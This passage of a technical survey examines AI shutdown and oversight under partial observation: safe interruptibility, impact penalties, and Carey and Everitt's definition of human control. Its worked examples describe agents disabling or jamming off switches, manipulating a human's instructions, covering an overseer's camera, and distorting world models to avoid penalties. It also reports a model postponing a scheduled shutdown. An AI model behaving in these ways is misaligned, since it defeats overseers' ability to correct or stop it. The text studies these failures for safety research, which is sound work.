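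El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then discard the interrupted steps. In the matching game, the second agent plays 0 in 10% of the rounds they keep, as it would without interruptions.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an example that Orseau and Armstrong cite, shows that deleting whole episodes can introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by proving that an interruption carries no information about the outcome once the state and action are known, but their proof requires the state to be visible. If the delivery robot discarded every step at which H overruled it, ten out of eleven of its remaining attempts at "go" would still be in the east bay, and it would still learn a value of 0.82.

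### Tests in small worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path crosses a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by detouring to a button.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

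Rainbow did so only after a change to its code made it record "up" when the interruption replaced its "left" with "up". Had it recorded "left", it would have attributed the lost reward to its own choice. The first step of the Q-learning argument therefore assumes that the agent, A, knows which action it actually carried out. The agents could see the whole grid, so the test did not cover states that look alike.

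In another test, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only in those episodes. The designers want it to take the long way every time. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Part of the problem here is that A can see whether the supervisor is present. If it could not, taking the shortcut would lose it 15 points on average, and it would take the long way unless that required more than 15 extra steps. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. Safe interruptibility does not address this failure, because the agent learns accurately from a reward that omits the penalty when the supervisor is absent.

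### What memory recovers

An agent with memory can tell apart some states that look alike. In Singh and colleagues' example, alternating between the two actions gives a return of at least 8 instead of −8. If the delivery robot remembers whether it crossed the road, it can unload in the east bay and wait in the west bay, for an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. H's interruptions on the road no longer affect what the robot learns, because each entry in its table now refers to one bay.

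*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) gives a general bound on the loss from remembering only the last few steps. It depends on the memory's length and on how quickly older observations stop mattering. In a numerical example, the relevant term shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each extra step, so ten steps reduce it to about 3%. But memory can't help if nothing A has observed distinguishes the states.

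A also remembers H's signals. Suppose the robot cannot tell the routes apart, but H still signals on four of every seven eastbound runs in the 70% case. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, A should act as would be best if H kept sending signals but they had no force. The best policy is then to unload after a signal, which proves that the bay is the east one, and to wait after silence. This averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If H goes home and stops signalling, the same policy averages 0.2, while always unloading would average 0.4. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition and still depend on H being there.

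Memory can also cause problems after an interruption. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that steer through traffic using incomplete sensor data and a neural network with memory. During an override, a supervisor flies the drone while the network continues to update its memory. When the network resumed control, its memory held less usable information about the task and the drone collided more often. They gave the network a signal showing when its actions had been replaced, and processed this signal separately from the sensor data. Their best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard network trained on the same kinds of interruption.

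Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions to look like the agent's own decisions, so that the agent would not treat them as part of the task. Conrad and colleagues' drones did better when they could recognise an interruption. The two papers address different problems, since the first is about what the agent learns over time and the second is about how well a drone flies immediately after an override.

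Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result that, unlike the Q-learning result, does not require A to see the state. Their agent considers a list of possible worlds, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its whole history, and sometimes explores at random. It satisfies the weaker version of safe interruptibility in every computable, deterministic world, including those with hidden states. But the theorem would not cover the delivery robot if a dispatcher sent it to a bay at random, and no computer could run the agent exactly.

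*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also allows randomness. Its agent maximises reward over all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity. It hands control to a trusted mentor at random times, to learn from the mentor, and whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it could therefore lose much more than it could gain by trying anything new.

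They prove that if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the agent never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$. This is a different guarantee from safe interruptibility, because it limits what the agent does instead of showing that interruptions leave its learning unbiased. It also does not depend on H noticing the danger and pressing a button, since the agent's own estimate triggers the handover.

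On Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, an agent that weights each step at 99% of the one before would still spend about 70% of its time under a mentor's control after a million steps, though this share eventually falls towards zero. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable, that the mentors must be safe, and that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

The theorem still needs the event to be visible in A's history, because the program that recognises $E$ reads only A's actions, observations and rewards. The event can therefore be "pushes a door", but not "breaks a vase behind a door" if nothing A receives reveals the breakage. The agent would wait for a mentor to push the first door, but the protection weakens each time the event recurs. The model also assumes that mentors choose their actions using only A's history, so the theorem does not cover a mentor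 who pushes doors safely because she can see the other side. An agent that learned from her example could push a door with a vase behind it.

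## Impact measures: side effects that are not observed

Designers may forget to mention the vase in the reward function. Impact measures guard against such omissions by penalizing large changes that A makes to the world, so H does not have to list every possible accident.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

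$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far A's actual state deviates from that baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Some irreversible changes are part of the job. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

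### The baseline

If the baseline is A's starting state, A has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, A takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

If the baseline is what would have happened had A never acted, A may undo its own work. Suppose A earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without A the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting the reward, A may put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty for that deviation.

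*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so A is penalized only once for each change. To include delayed effects, A simulates what would follow from each option if it did nothing afterwards.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this baseline can also fail. The agent A opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so A has no incentive to close the door.

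### Reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, counts the states that A can no longer reach. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor of at most 1. Then

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\ R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}$$

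In the second formula, $x$ is A's actual state, $b$ is the baseline state and $n$ is the number of states. When $\gamma_r=1$, $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which A can ever reach $y$ from $x$.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which may be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that A could expect to earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. A's reward becomes

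$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Breaking a vase makes A less able to achieve goals that involve the vase. Turner and colleagues hope that if A preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which the designers may not yet have specified.

The future-tasks method adds a bonus instead of a penalty. A earns the bonus for being able to complete a randomly drawn later task, but only if a reference agent that had followed the baseline could complete that task too. In deterministic worlds, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

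### What happens at the off switch

Relative reachability penalises only losses of reachability. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an A that disables the switch can reach more states than it could in the baseline, so it incurs no penalty for staying on. For this reason, Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced their method, had already presented it as a way to increase corrigibility.

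Suppose the only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step that A is on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points, and being off is worth 0. If A has two steps in which to disable the switch, comparing single actions gives a penalty of at most 1 point before scaling. This is because A could do nothing now and disable the switch at the next step. Simulating both branches past the deadline gives a penalty of the full 250 points.

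The size of this penalty depends on how likely A thinks H is to press the switch. Suppose A can jam the switch and later release it, so that jamming changes nothing else. If A expects H to press with probability 0.3, jamming raises A's attainable utility by 75 points. If H rarely notices danger and A puts the probability at 0.001, jamming raises it by 0.25 points. An observant H can cause a similar problem if she presses only in response to harmful behaviour, since she has no reason to press while A is idle. The idle branch then contains no shutdown, and jamming changes A's attainable utility only through auxiliary goals whose pursuit would later have made her press.

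### The vase behind the door

Both measures are functions of the true state, since $R$ takes two states and $Q_i$ takes a state and an action. The baseline is a state that may never occur, so computing the penalty also requires a model of what would have happened. Assuming access to the true state and this model is an agent-side assumption if A computes the penalty and a scoring-side assumption if its trainers do.

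Suppose a vase stands behind a door. The robot earns 10 points if it pushes through the door, which breaks the vase, and 8 points if it takes a longer route, which leaves the vase intact. The task reward doesn't depend on the vase. There are four states, since the robot can be outside or inside and the vase can be intact or broken. Let $\gamma_r=1$, with the penalty applied once, at the end of the run.

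From the starting state, the robot can reach all four states. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so $d_{RR}$ is 2/4 = 0.5. With $\beta$ = 10, pushing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the robot takes the longer route.

Suppose the robot computes reachability over its observations, and its sensors show only whether it is outside or inside, not whether the vase is intact or broken. The robot can still reach both observations after breaking the vase, so the penalty is zero and no value of $\beta$ will make it take the longer route. Attainable utility fails in the same way, because if two states lead to the same observations whatever A does next, any auxiliary reward based on observations has the same value in both.

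The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the longer route scratches the robot's camera lens. The scratch leaves a mark on every later picture but does not affect the robot's work or anything H cares about. The robot can no longer take unmarked pictures, so it loses half of its possible observations and receives a 5-point penalty.

| Route, with $\beta$ = 10 | Score with a penalty on states | Score with a penalty on observations |
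|---|---|---|
| Through the door, breaking the vase | 5 | **10** |
| Longer route | **8** | 8 |
| Longer route, scratching the lens | **8** | 3 |

A robot that knows a vase might be there can average the state-based penalty over its beliefs, and Nayebi's proof uses a penalty based on beliefs. If the robot thinks the probability of a vase is 0.3, the average penalty for pushing is $0.15\beta$, so it takes the longer route only if $\beta$ is above about 13. At a probability of 0.01, $\beta$ has to be above 400. A weight that high could stop the robot from doing much useful work.

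### Tests in which A could see the harm

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner (a test from Leike and colleagues), bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. For each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random.

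The planning agents had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. A model-free agent learned over 6,000 episodes and compared only single actions.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
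| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the off-switch world, the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, so an agent that leaves the switch alone never reaches its goal. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those weights the penalty for ending an episode at the goal exceeds the reward for getting there.

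A's input was the state of the grid, including a warning light that came on one step before shutdown. A could see the crate, the person and the switch, but not the step count. The results are useful for choosing a baseline and a measure when A has a perfect model, but they don't cover effects that A cannot see.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar off-switch test, also with a perfect model for the baseline. When the baseline assumed A had never acted, the reachability and attainable-utility agents disabled the switch if the penalty covered only decreases, but left it alone if the penalty covered all changes. With the starting-state baseline, every version left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

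The choice of penalty weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each world, using a score of true performance that A never received. Designers can tune the weight this way only if they can already tell which outcomes are harmful.

The future-tasks experiments need less information. There, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight that still let A finish its task. They estimated the baseline from A's own experience of doing nothing. For states where A had not tried doing nothing, they assumed that the state would stay the same. An exact version of the method avoided interference in the sushi world and side effects in the vase and box worlds. A neural-network version, which can handle larger worlds, caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 0.22 in the box world,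 compared with 1 in each for an agent with no bonus.

### A penalty computed from pictures

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) came closer to a penalty on observations. They used SafeLife, a set of tasks built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A earns points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Its task reward ignores green cells, but the experimenters measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without A.

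The penalty used a single auxiliary reward. An agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress small grayscale images of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
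|---|---|---|
| Building in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |

When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random combination of pixel values, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. A simpler method, which penalized any change from the initial state, prevented more side effects than the main method in some static tasks but lowered the task reward. With that penalty, A usually earned nothing in the task with yellow cells.

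These results are good evidence that even a crude summary of a picture can replace the state when the harm is visible in the picture. At each step A saw a 25 × 25 window of cells centred on itself, and the green cells were visible in the game. Turner and colleagues write that nobody had yet evaluated the method in partially observable worlds. They also warn that A's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from it.

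Their 2019 paper has a more promising idea for hidden effects, which is to train A on related tasks, such as handling vases, and use those as the auxiliary goals. If the trainers could see behind the doors, A could learn that pushing a closed door sometimes lowers its score on the vase task, and the penalty would include the average loss. Because the loss is averaged, the penalty would protect a particular vase only if such accidents were common enough in training.

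### Moving the judgement to overseers

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the problems with choosing a baseline, a measure and a weight. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a highway, because the car would crash. One proposal to stop A from undoing its work is to reward every state in which the task is complete, but this gives A a reason to prevent shutdown and keep collecting the reward.

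Lindner and colleagues do not list partial observation among their challenges, but one of their examples comes close. A chemical plant loses points for the mass of its waste, so a small amount of toxic waste scores better than a larger amount of oxygen. A sensor that measured only mass would lead to the same mistake. They also suggest that a high penalty could prompt A to ask its designers for feedback. At the door, the observation-based penalty is zero, so the robot would not ask.

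Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for action $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|$$

where $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0$ is a default action that does no harm. A chooses the action with the highest value of $U-\lambda_t\Delta$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. After each step, the weight changes according to the loss $\ell_t$, a measure of harm between 0 and 1:

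$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ is the step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to time $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make A always choose the default. The starting weight $\lambda_0$ must not exceed $\bar\lambda+\eta$.

The overseers can give a score without knowing the true state, but the proof requires $\Delta$ to be positive for every action other than the default. Suppose the longer route is the default and A prefers the door by 2 points. If the overseers' scores for the two routes differ by 2 in total, $\bar\lambda$ is 1. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\lambda_0$ = 0, the bound comes within 0.05 of the target after 220 steps. If the scores differ by 0.01, getting that close takes about 40,000 steps. If the overseers score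 both routes the same, no weight makes A choose the longer one.

The theorem also requires the controller to observe each loss exactly. Overman and Bayati extend it to delays and to random errors that average out, but missed harm always makes the observed loss too low. If H notices a random half of the broken vases, a controller with a 5% target can allow a true rate of 10%. If she notices none, $\lambda$ falls at every step and A becomes less cautious.

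The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. In each of ten runs of one game, five weaker models oversaw a stronger one for 100 steps.

| Target rate | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method came close to its targets and lost little reward at the looser ones. Another call to the stronger model counted the violations, and this count determined both the loss and the default action. The experiment therefore tests the controller when it has a violation count for every available action. In a second experiment, overseers reviewed code from an agent instructed to plant vulnerabilities. The overseers saw only part of each codebase, but the experimenters knew which code was bad and gave the controller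 the exact loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice such labels may be rare or come from a fallible judge.

### When A supplies the model

An advanced A would probably have to estimate its impact with its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that this gives A an incentive to distort the model so that its actions appear to have little impact. In the door example with $\beta$ = 10, the robot pushes if it puts the probability of a vase below 0.4, or if it is sure there is a vase but thinks there is more than a 60% chance it would have broken anyway. Either belief lets the robot earn 10 points instead of 8.

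A distorted model would usually make A worse at its task, which limits the distortion. But the task reward often ignores side effects, so A may lose no reward by leaving them out of its model. If A learned its model only to earn task reward, the model could omit the vase without any deception. If trainers instead compute the penalty from A's reports, an A with an accurate model can avoid the penalty by reporting that the doorway is clear.

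Naiff and Goel propose restating impact measures for partially observable worlds by comparing sequences of observations. This would make the assumption explicit, but the penalty for the vase would still be zero unless some observation depended on the vase. They also question the usual way of tuning the weight, which is to start high and lower it until A does something useful. Because A may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not, the designers could lower the weight too far without noticing.

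An older proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein treats an action as low-impact if later events would give little evidence of whether the agent A had taken it. If those events include only what the human H can observe, A can reduce its impact penalty by clearing away the pieces of something it broke.

A can also affect H's knowledge without lasting physical damage. If the robot hangs a sheet over H's camera and can take it down again, relative reachability with $\gamma_r=1$ gives a penalty of zero, even though H may miss the moment when she should have pressed the switch. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies harmful changes to what others know or believe, and extends an existing method to avoid some of them in certain cases. Penalizing the sheet for its effect on H's knowledge would require a model of what she can see and what she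 would conclude from it.

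## A definition of human control that states what the human must know

Penalties on physical side effects give A little reason to keep H informed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes H's information part of the definition of control by requiring A to ensure that she is vigilant. The off-switch theorem left this premise implicit in H's policy, but here it is an explicit condition that A's behaviour can satisfy or violate.

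### A diagram of who can see what

Carey and Everitt use structural causal influence models, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Most variables follow a fixed rule that depends on chance and on the variables with arrows into them. Utility variables score the outcome. Decision variables follow a rule that A chooses, and the arrows into a decision show what A can observe when it decides. Garber and colleagues point out that these models represent partial observability by letting only some variables feed into a decision.

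In the running example, A is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The diagram has six variables:

- $M$ is A's first decision. It is 1 if A manipulates H and 0 if it does not.
- $L$ is 1 if H values the conversation and 0 if she does not, with equal probability. No arrow leads from $L$ to either of A's decisions.
- $I$ is H's instruction, with arrows from $M$ and $L$. It is 0 if she asks for shutdown and 1 if she lets A continue.
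- $D_2$ is A's second decision, with an arrow from $I$.
- $S$ is 0 if A has shut down and 1 if it is still running. Its arrow comes from $D_2$.
- $U$ is H's utility, with arrows from $S$ and $L$.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the rules as

$$I = M\oplus L,\qquad S = D_2,\qquad U = S(2L-1)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. Without manipulation, H asks for shutdown exactly when she dislikes the conversation. Manipulation reverses her instruction.

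H's instruction can follow any rule, rational or not. The model also separates her instruction ($I$) from A's decision ($D_2$) and from the shutdown ($S$). It can represent a loose wire as an extra variable between $I$ and $D_2$, and a subagent that outlives A as one between $D_2$ and $S$.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let $o$ stand for the values of all the variables with arrows into H's instruction, which Carey and Everitt treat as her available information. Let $U_0$ be the utility she would have received if A had shut down. They define three conditions:

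- **Obedience:** $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(I=0))=1$. The "do" means that somebody sets the instruction to "shut down" from outside, so A must obey even requests that H would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** H asks for shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]<\mathbb{E}[U_0\mid o]$. A *ensures vigilance* if this holds with probability 1.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_0]\geq 0$, where 0 is a neutral level of utility. Shutting A down does no harm on average.

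A policy that meets all three is shutdown instructable. A weaker version requires A to obey only the requests that H actually makes.

Caution stops A from making itself indispensable. Suppose A is a robot that props up a heavy shelf with its own arm, so that H loses 50 points if A shuts down and 40 if it continues. A vigilant H does not ask for shutdown, so she loses 40 points even though the robot is perfectly obedient.

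All of the chatbot's policies are cautious, because shutdown always gives 0. They differ on the other two conditions:

| A's policy | Obedient | H vigilant | H's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone, obey | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Leave H alone, never stop | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite of what she asks | No | Yes | 0.5 |

In the last row, H counts as vigilant even though she always asks for the opposite of what she wants. The definition uses A's actual policy, and this chatbot stops whenever stopping is better for her.

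### Why the three conditions protect H

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy gives H an expected utility of at least 0. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the observations at which A's policy is worse for H than shutdown, so that $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]<\mathbb{E}[U_0\mid o]$.
2. By vigilance, H asks for shutdown at every one of them.
3. By obedience, A then shuts down, so $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]=\mathbb{E}[U_0\mid o]$.
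4. At every other observation, $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]\geq\mathbb{E}[U_0\mid o]$, because step 1 left it out.
5. Averaging over all observations gives $\mathbb{E}[U]\geq\mathbb{E}[U_0]$. A's second decision comes too late to change what H saw.
6. By caution, $\mathbb{E}[U_0]\geq 0$.

The argument uses vigilance only in step 2. There, H only has to be right on average over the states that look the same to her, whereas the corresponding step of the off-switch theorem requires her to know whether the action is good or bad in every state. Step 3 contradicts step 1, so an obedient A and a vigilant H never reach an observation at which shutdown would have been better in expectation.

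The result sets a minimum and no more. An agent that always shuts down harmlessly also satisfies it.

### Shutting down without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. Carey and Everitt therefore also define shutdown alignment, under which A shuts down whenever $\mathbb{E}[U\mid o]<\mathbb{E}[U_0\mid o]$, whether or not H asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together give the same minimum, because shutdown alignment replaces steps 2 and 3 of the proof.

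Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A shutdown-aligned policy is also shutdown instructable in the weaker sense if A is cautious, does not always shut down, and controls whether shutdown happens. A must also be uncertain enough about H's values to consider it possible that shutdown is better for her whenever she asks for it or fails to be vigilant. Such an agent cannot be aligned by guessing what she wants, so it has to let her give a sound instruction and then follow it.

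The chatbot that manipulates H and does the opposite of what she asks is shutdown aligned, but it leaves her without control. If she came to care only about being obeyed, she would get −1 from this chatbot and 0 from shutdown. Alexander Turner proposed a test for such cases called non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive for a given set of changes in H's values and behaviour if it is at least as good for her as shutdown under every change in the set.

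Carey and Everitt prove that A is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. To prove that non-obstruction implies obedience and vigilance, they take a policy that ignores some request or lets H miss some danger. They then construct values under which that case is arbitrarily bad for her.

The theorem excludes changes that make H less vigilant, such as paying less attention. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them to act. An agent that behaves well for months could therefore cause a change that the theorem excludes.

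### Which methods secure which property

Carey and Everitt compare three earlier methods with a new one:

| Method | Property secured | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | The first moves it selects ensure vigilance and leave A able to obey; either instruction is always possible; shutdown is harmless on average |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The policies it selects ensure vigilance and are cautious; some policy is obedient |
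| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | A knows H's values and observations; A controls shutdown; H never asks for shutdown when continuing is better |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions, and A can tell which policies do |

Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016, under which A scores each plan in two imagined worlds. In one, somebody has set H's instruction to "continue", and A receives its normal reward. In the other, somebody has set it to "shut down", and A loses $k$ points if it keeps running.

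Unlike utility indifference, this gives A a reason to mend a broken shutdown wire. If the box robot leaves the wire alone and delivers, it scores $10-k$ over the two worlds. If it gives up 1 point to mend the wire, it scores 9, so it mends the wire whenever $k$ is above 1.

But neither form of indifference gives A a reason to inform H. Warning her about a vase behind the door would change only what she is likely to ask, and A ignores that effect because it plans as if her instruction were already settled. The theorems for both methods assume that the selected policies ensure vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, A manipulates H under both methods, so that she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she wants it. Although A obeys every request, H gets −1/4 on average, which is less than she would get from shutdown.

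For cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the theorem instead places the knowledge requirement on A, which must know H's values and everything she has observed. A then learns nothing useful from her instruction. Similarly, Garber and colleagues show that A never needs to ask an H whose observations are redundant.

This method can also go wrong if A misunderstands how H responds to manipulation. In another example, H prefers one of three options. A expects that a manipulated H will name the option after the one she prefers, so it manipulates her and corrects for the shift. She gets more than 2/3 if A is right, but −2/3 if she names her true preference despite the manipulation. An agent that follows her instruction without manipulating her gives her 2/3 in both cases.

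The new method, constrained optimisation, maximises any chosen reward over policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. The guarantee follows from the definition, but A has to understand all three conditions.

### A covered camera

Vigilance does not require H to have good observations. A variant of the robot and vase example illustrates this. The payoffs are still 10 for a clean delivery, −20 for a smashed vase and 0 for stopping, but H's camera now shows whether a vase stands behind the door, and the robot can cover the lens first. With a clear view, H asks for shutdown exactly when there is a vase.

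| Camera | H's response | Vase in 30% of runs | Vase in 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stops the robot if she sees a vase | 7, vigilant | 5, vigilant |
| Covered | Lets the robot continue | 1, vigilant | −5, not vigilant |
| Covered | Asks for shutdown | 0, vigilant | 0, vigilant |

The −5 in the table shows why the definition requires more than obedience. The robot obeys every request, like the agent that always reported "good", but it fails to ensure vigilance.

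But if vases are present in only 30% of runs, H counts as vigilant even though her observation is useless. The robot can cover the lens, break a vase in three of every ten deliveries and still be shutdown instructable. Constrained optimisation would select this behaviour if the robot earned 10 points per delivery and H let it continue, because the robot would average 10 points per run with the camera covered and 7 with it clear.

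Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. This claim is too strong, since the robot avoids shutdown in three runs out of ten by withholding information. Their theorem rules out withholding information only when doing so leaves H worse off on average than shutdown would. One could require H to ask for shutdown whenever shutdown is better in the true state, but that would bring back the perfect-observation assumption.

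Good reasoning is not enough for vigilance either, because the averages in the definition use the true probabilities and A's actual policy, not H's beliefs about them. Suppose H has good reason to think that vases are present in 10% of runs when the true figure is 50%. If she lets the robot continue with the camera covered, she is not vigilant. An H who always asks for shutdown is vigilant even if she knows nothing. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and add that more information about A's future behaviour lets H stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

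### Nayebi's version

Nayebi restates vigilance for the partially observable off-switch game. H must press the switch whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[u_a(S)\mid O^H,a_A,m_A]<\mathbb{E}[u_o(S)\mid O^H,a_A,m_A]$$

where $S$ is now the state, $u_a$ and $u_o$ are the payoffs with and without the action, $a_A$ is A's move and $m_A$ is its message. Both versions are relative to what H has observed, so the covered camera causes the same problem in each. But Nayebi explicitly includes A's move and message, and so requires H to draw the right conclusion from them.

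This changes the verdict on Tong's warehouse operator, who infers nothing from the robot's request. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the grasp is worth −840 on average when it asks, so an operator who allows the grasp fails Nayebi's condition. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the verdict depends on the diagram. If an arrow leads from the request to the operator's instruction, she fails. If the modeller leaves out the arrow because the operator ignores requests, the average also covers safe grasps and comes to 49, so she counts as vigilant.

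Nayebi also assumes that H is vigilant, and uses this assumption to prove that an agent with ranked objectives benefits H. Carey and Everitt instead require A to ensure that H is vigilant, so an agent that misleads H into a lapse violates their definition.

### Who could check

An outside tester can check obedience without knowing what H values. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests that no user had made, which is essentially what the "do" in the definition describes. In one case, the model Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because its finished fix was "unsubmitted". A tester can recognise that as disobedience without judging whether the fix was worth submitting.

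Vigilance and caution both depend on H's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had this function could build an agent to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for instructions. H cannot check her own vigilance when the camera is covered. A might be able to check it, but A is the agent being tested.

An inspector could check some cases afterwards by looking behind the door. With the payoffs above, H should stop the robot if it breaks a vase in more than a third of deliveries. If the true rate is 30%, the inspector would need about 750 deliveries before the standard error fell to half the gap between 30% and one third. That sample would cover only one observation, "camera covered", while a real supervisor sees thousands of different screens. The inspector must also see the damage that H missed and know how much she minds it.

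Carey and Everitt suggest ways to support vigilance without full knowledge of H's values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, designers could train A to spell out the plan's consequences, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. In the later thesis, Carey writes that researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know.

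## Five ranked objectives: a corrigibility proof for partial observation

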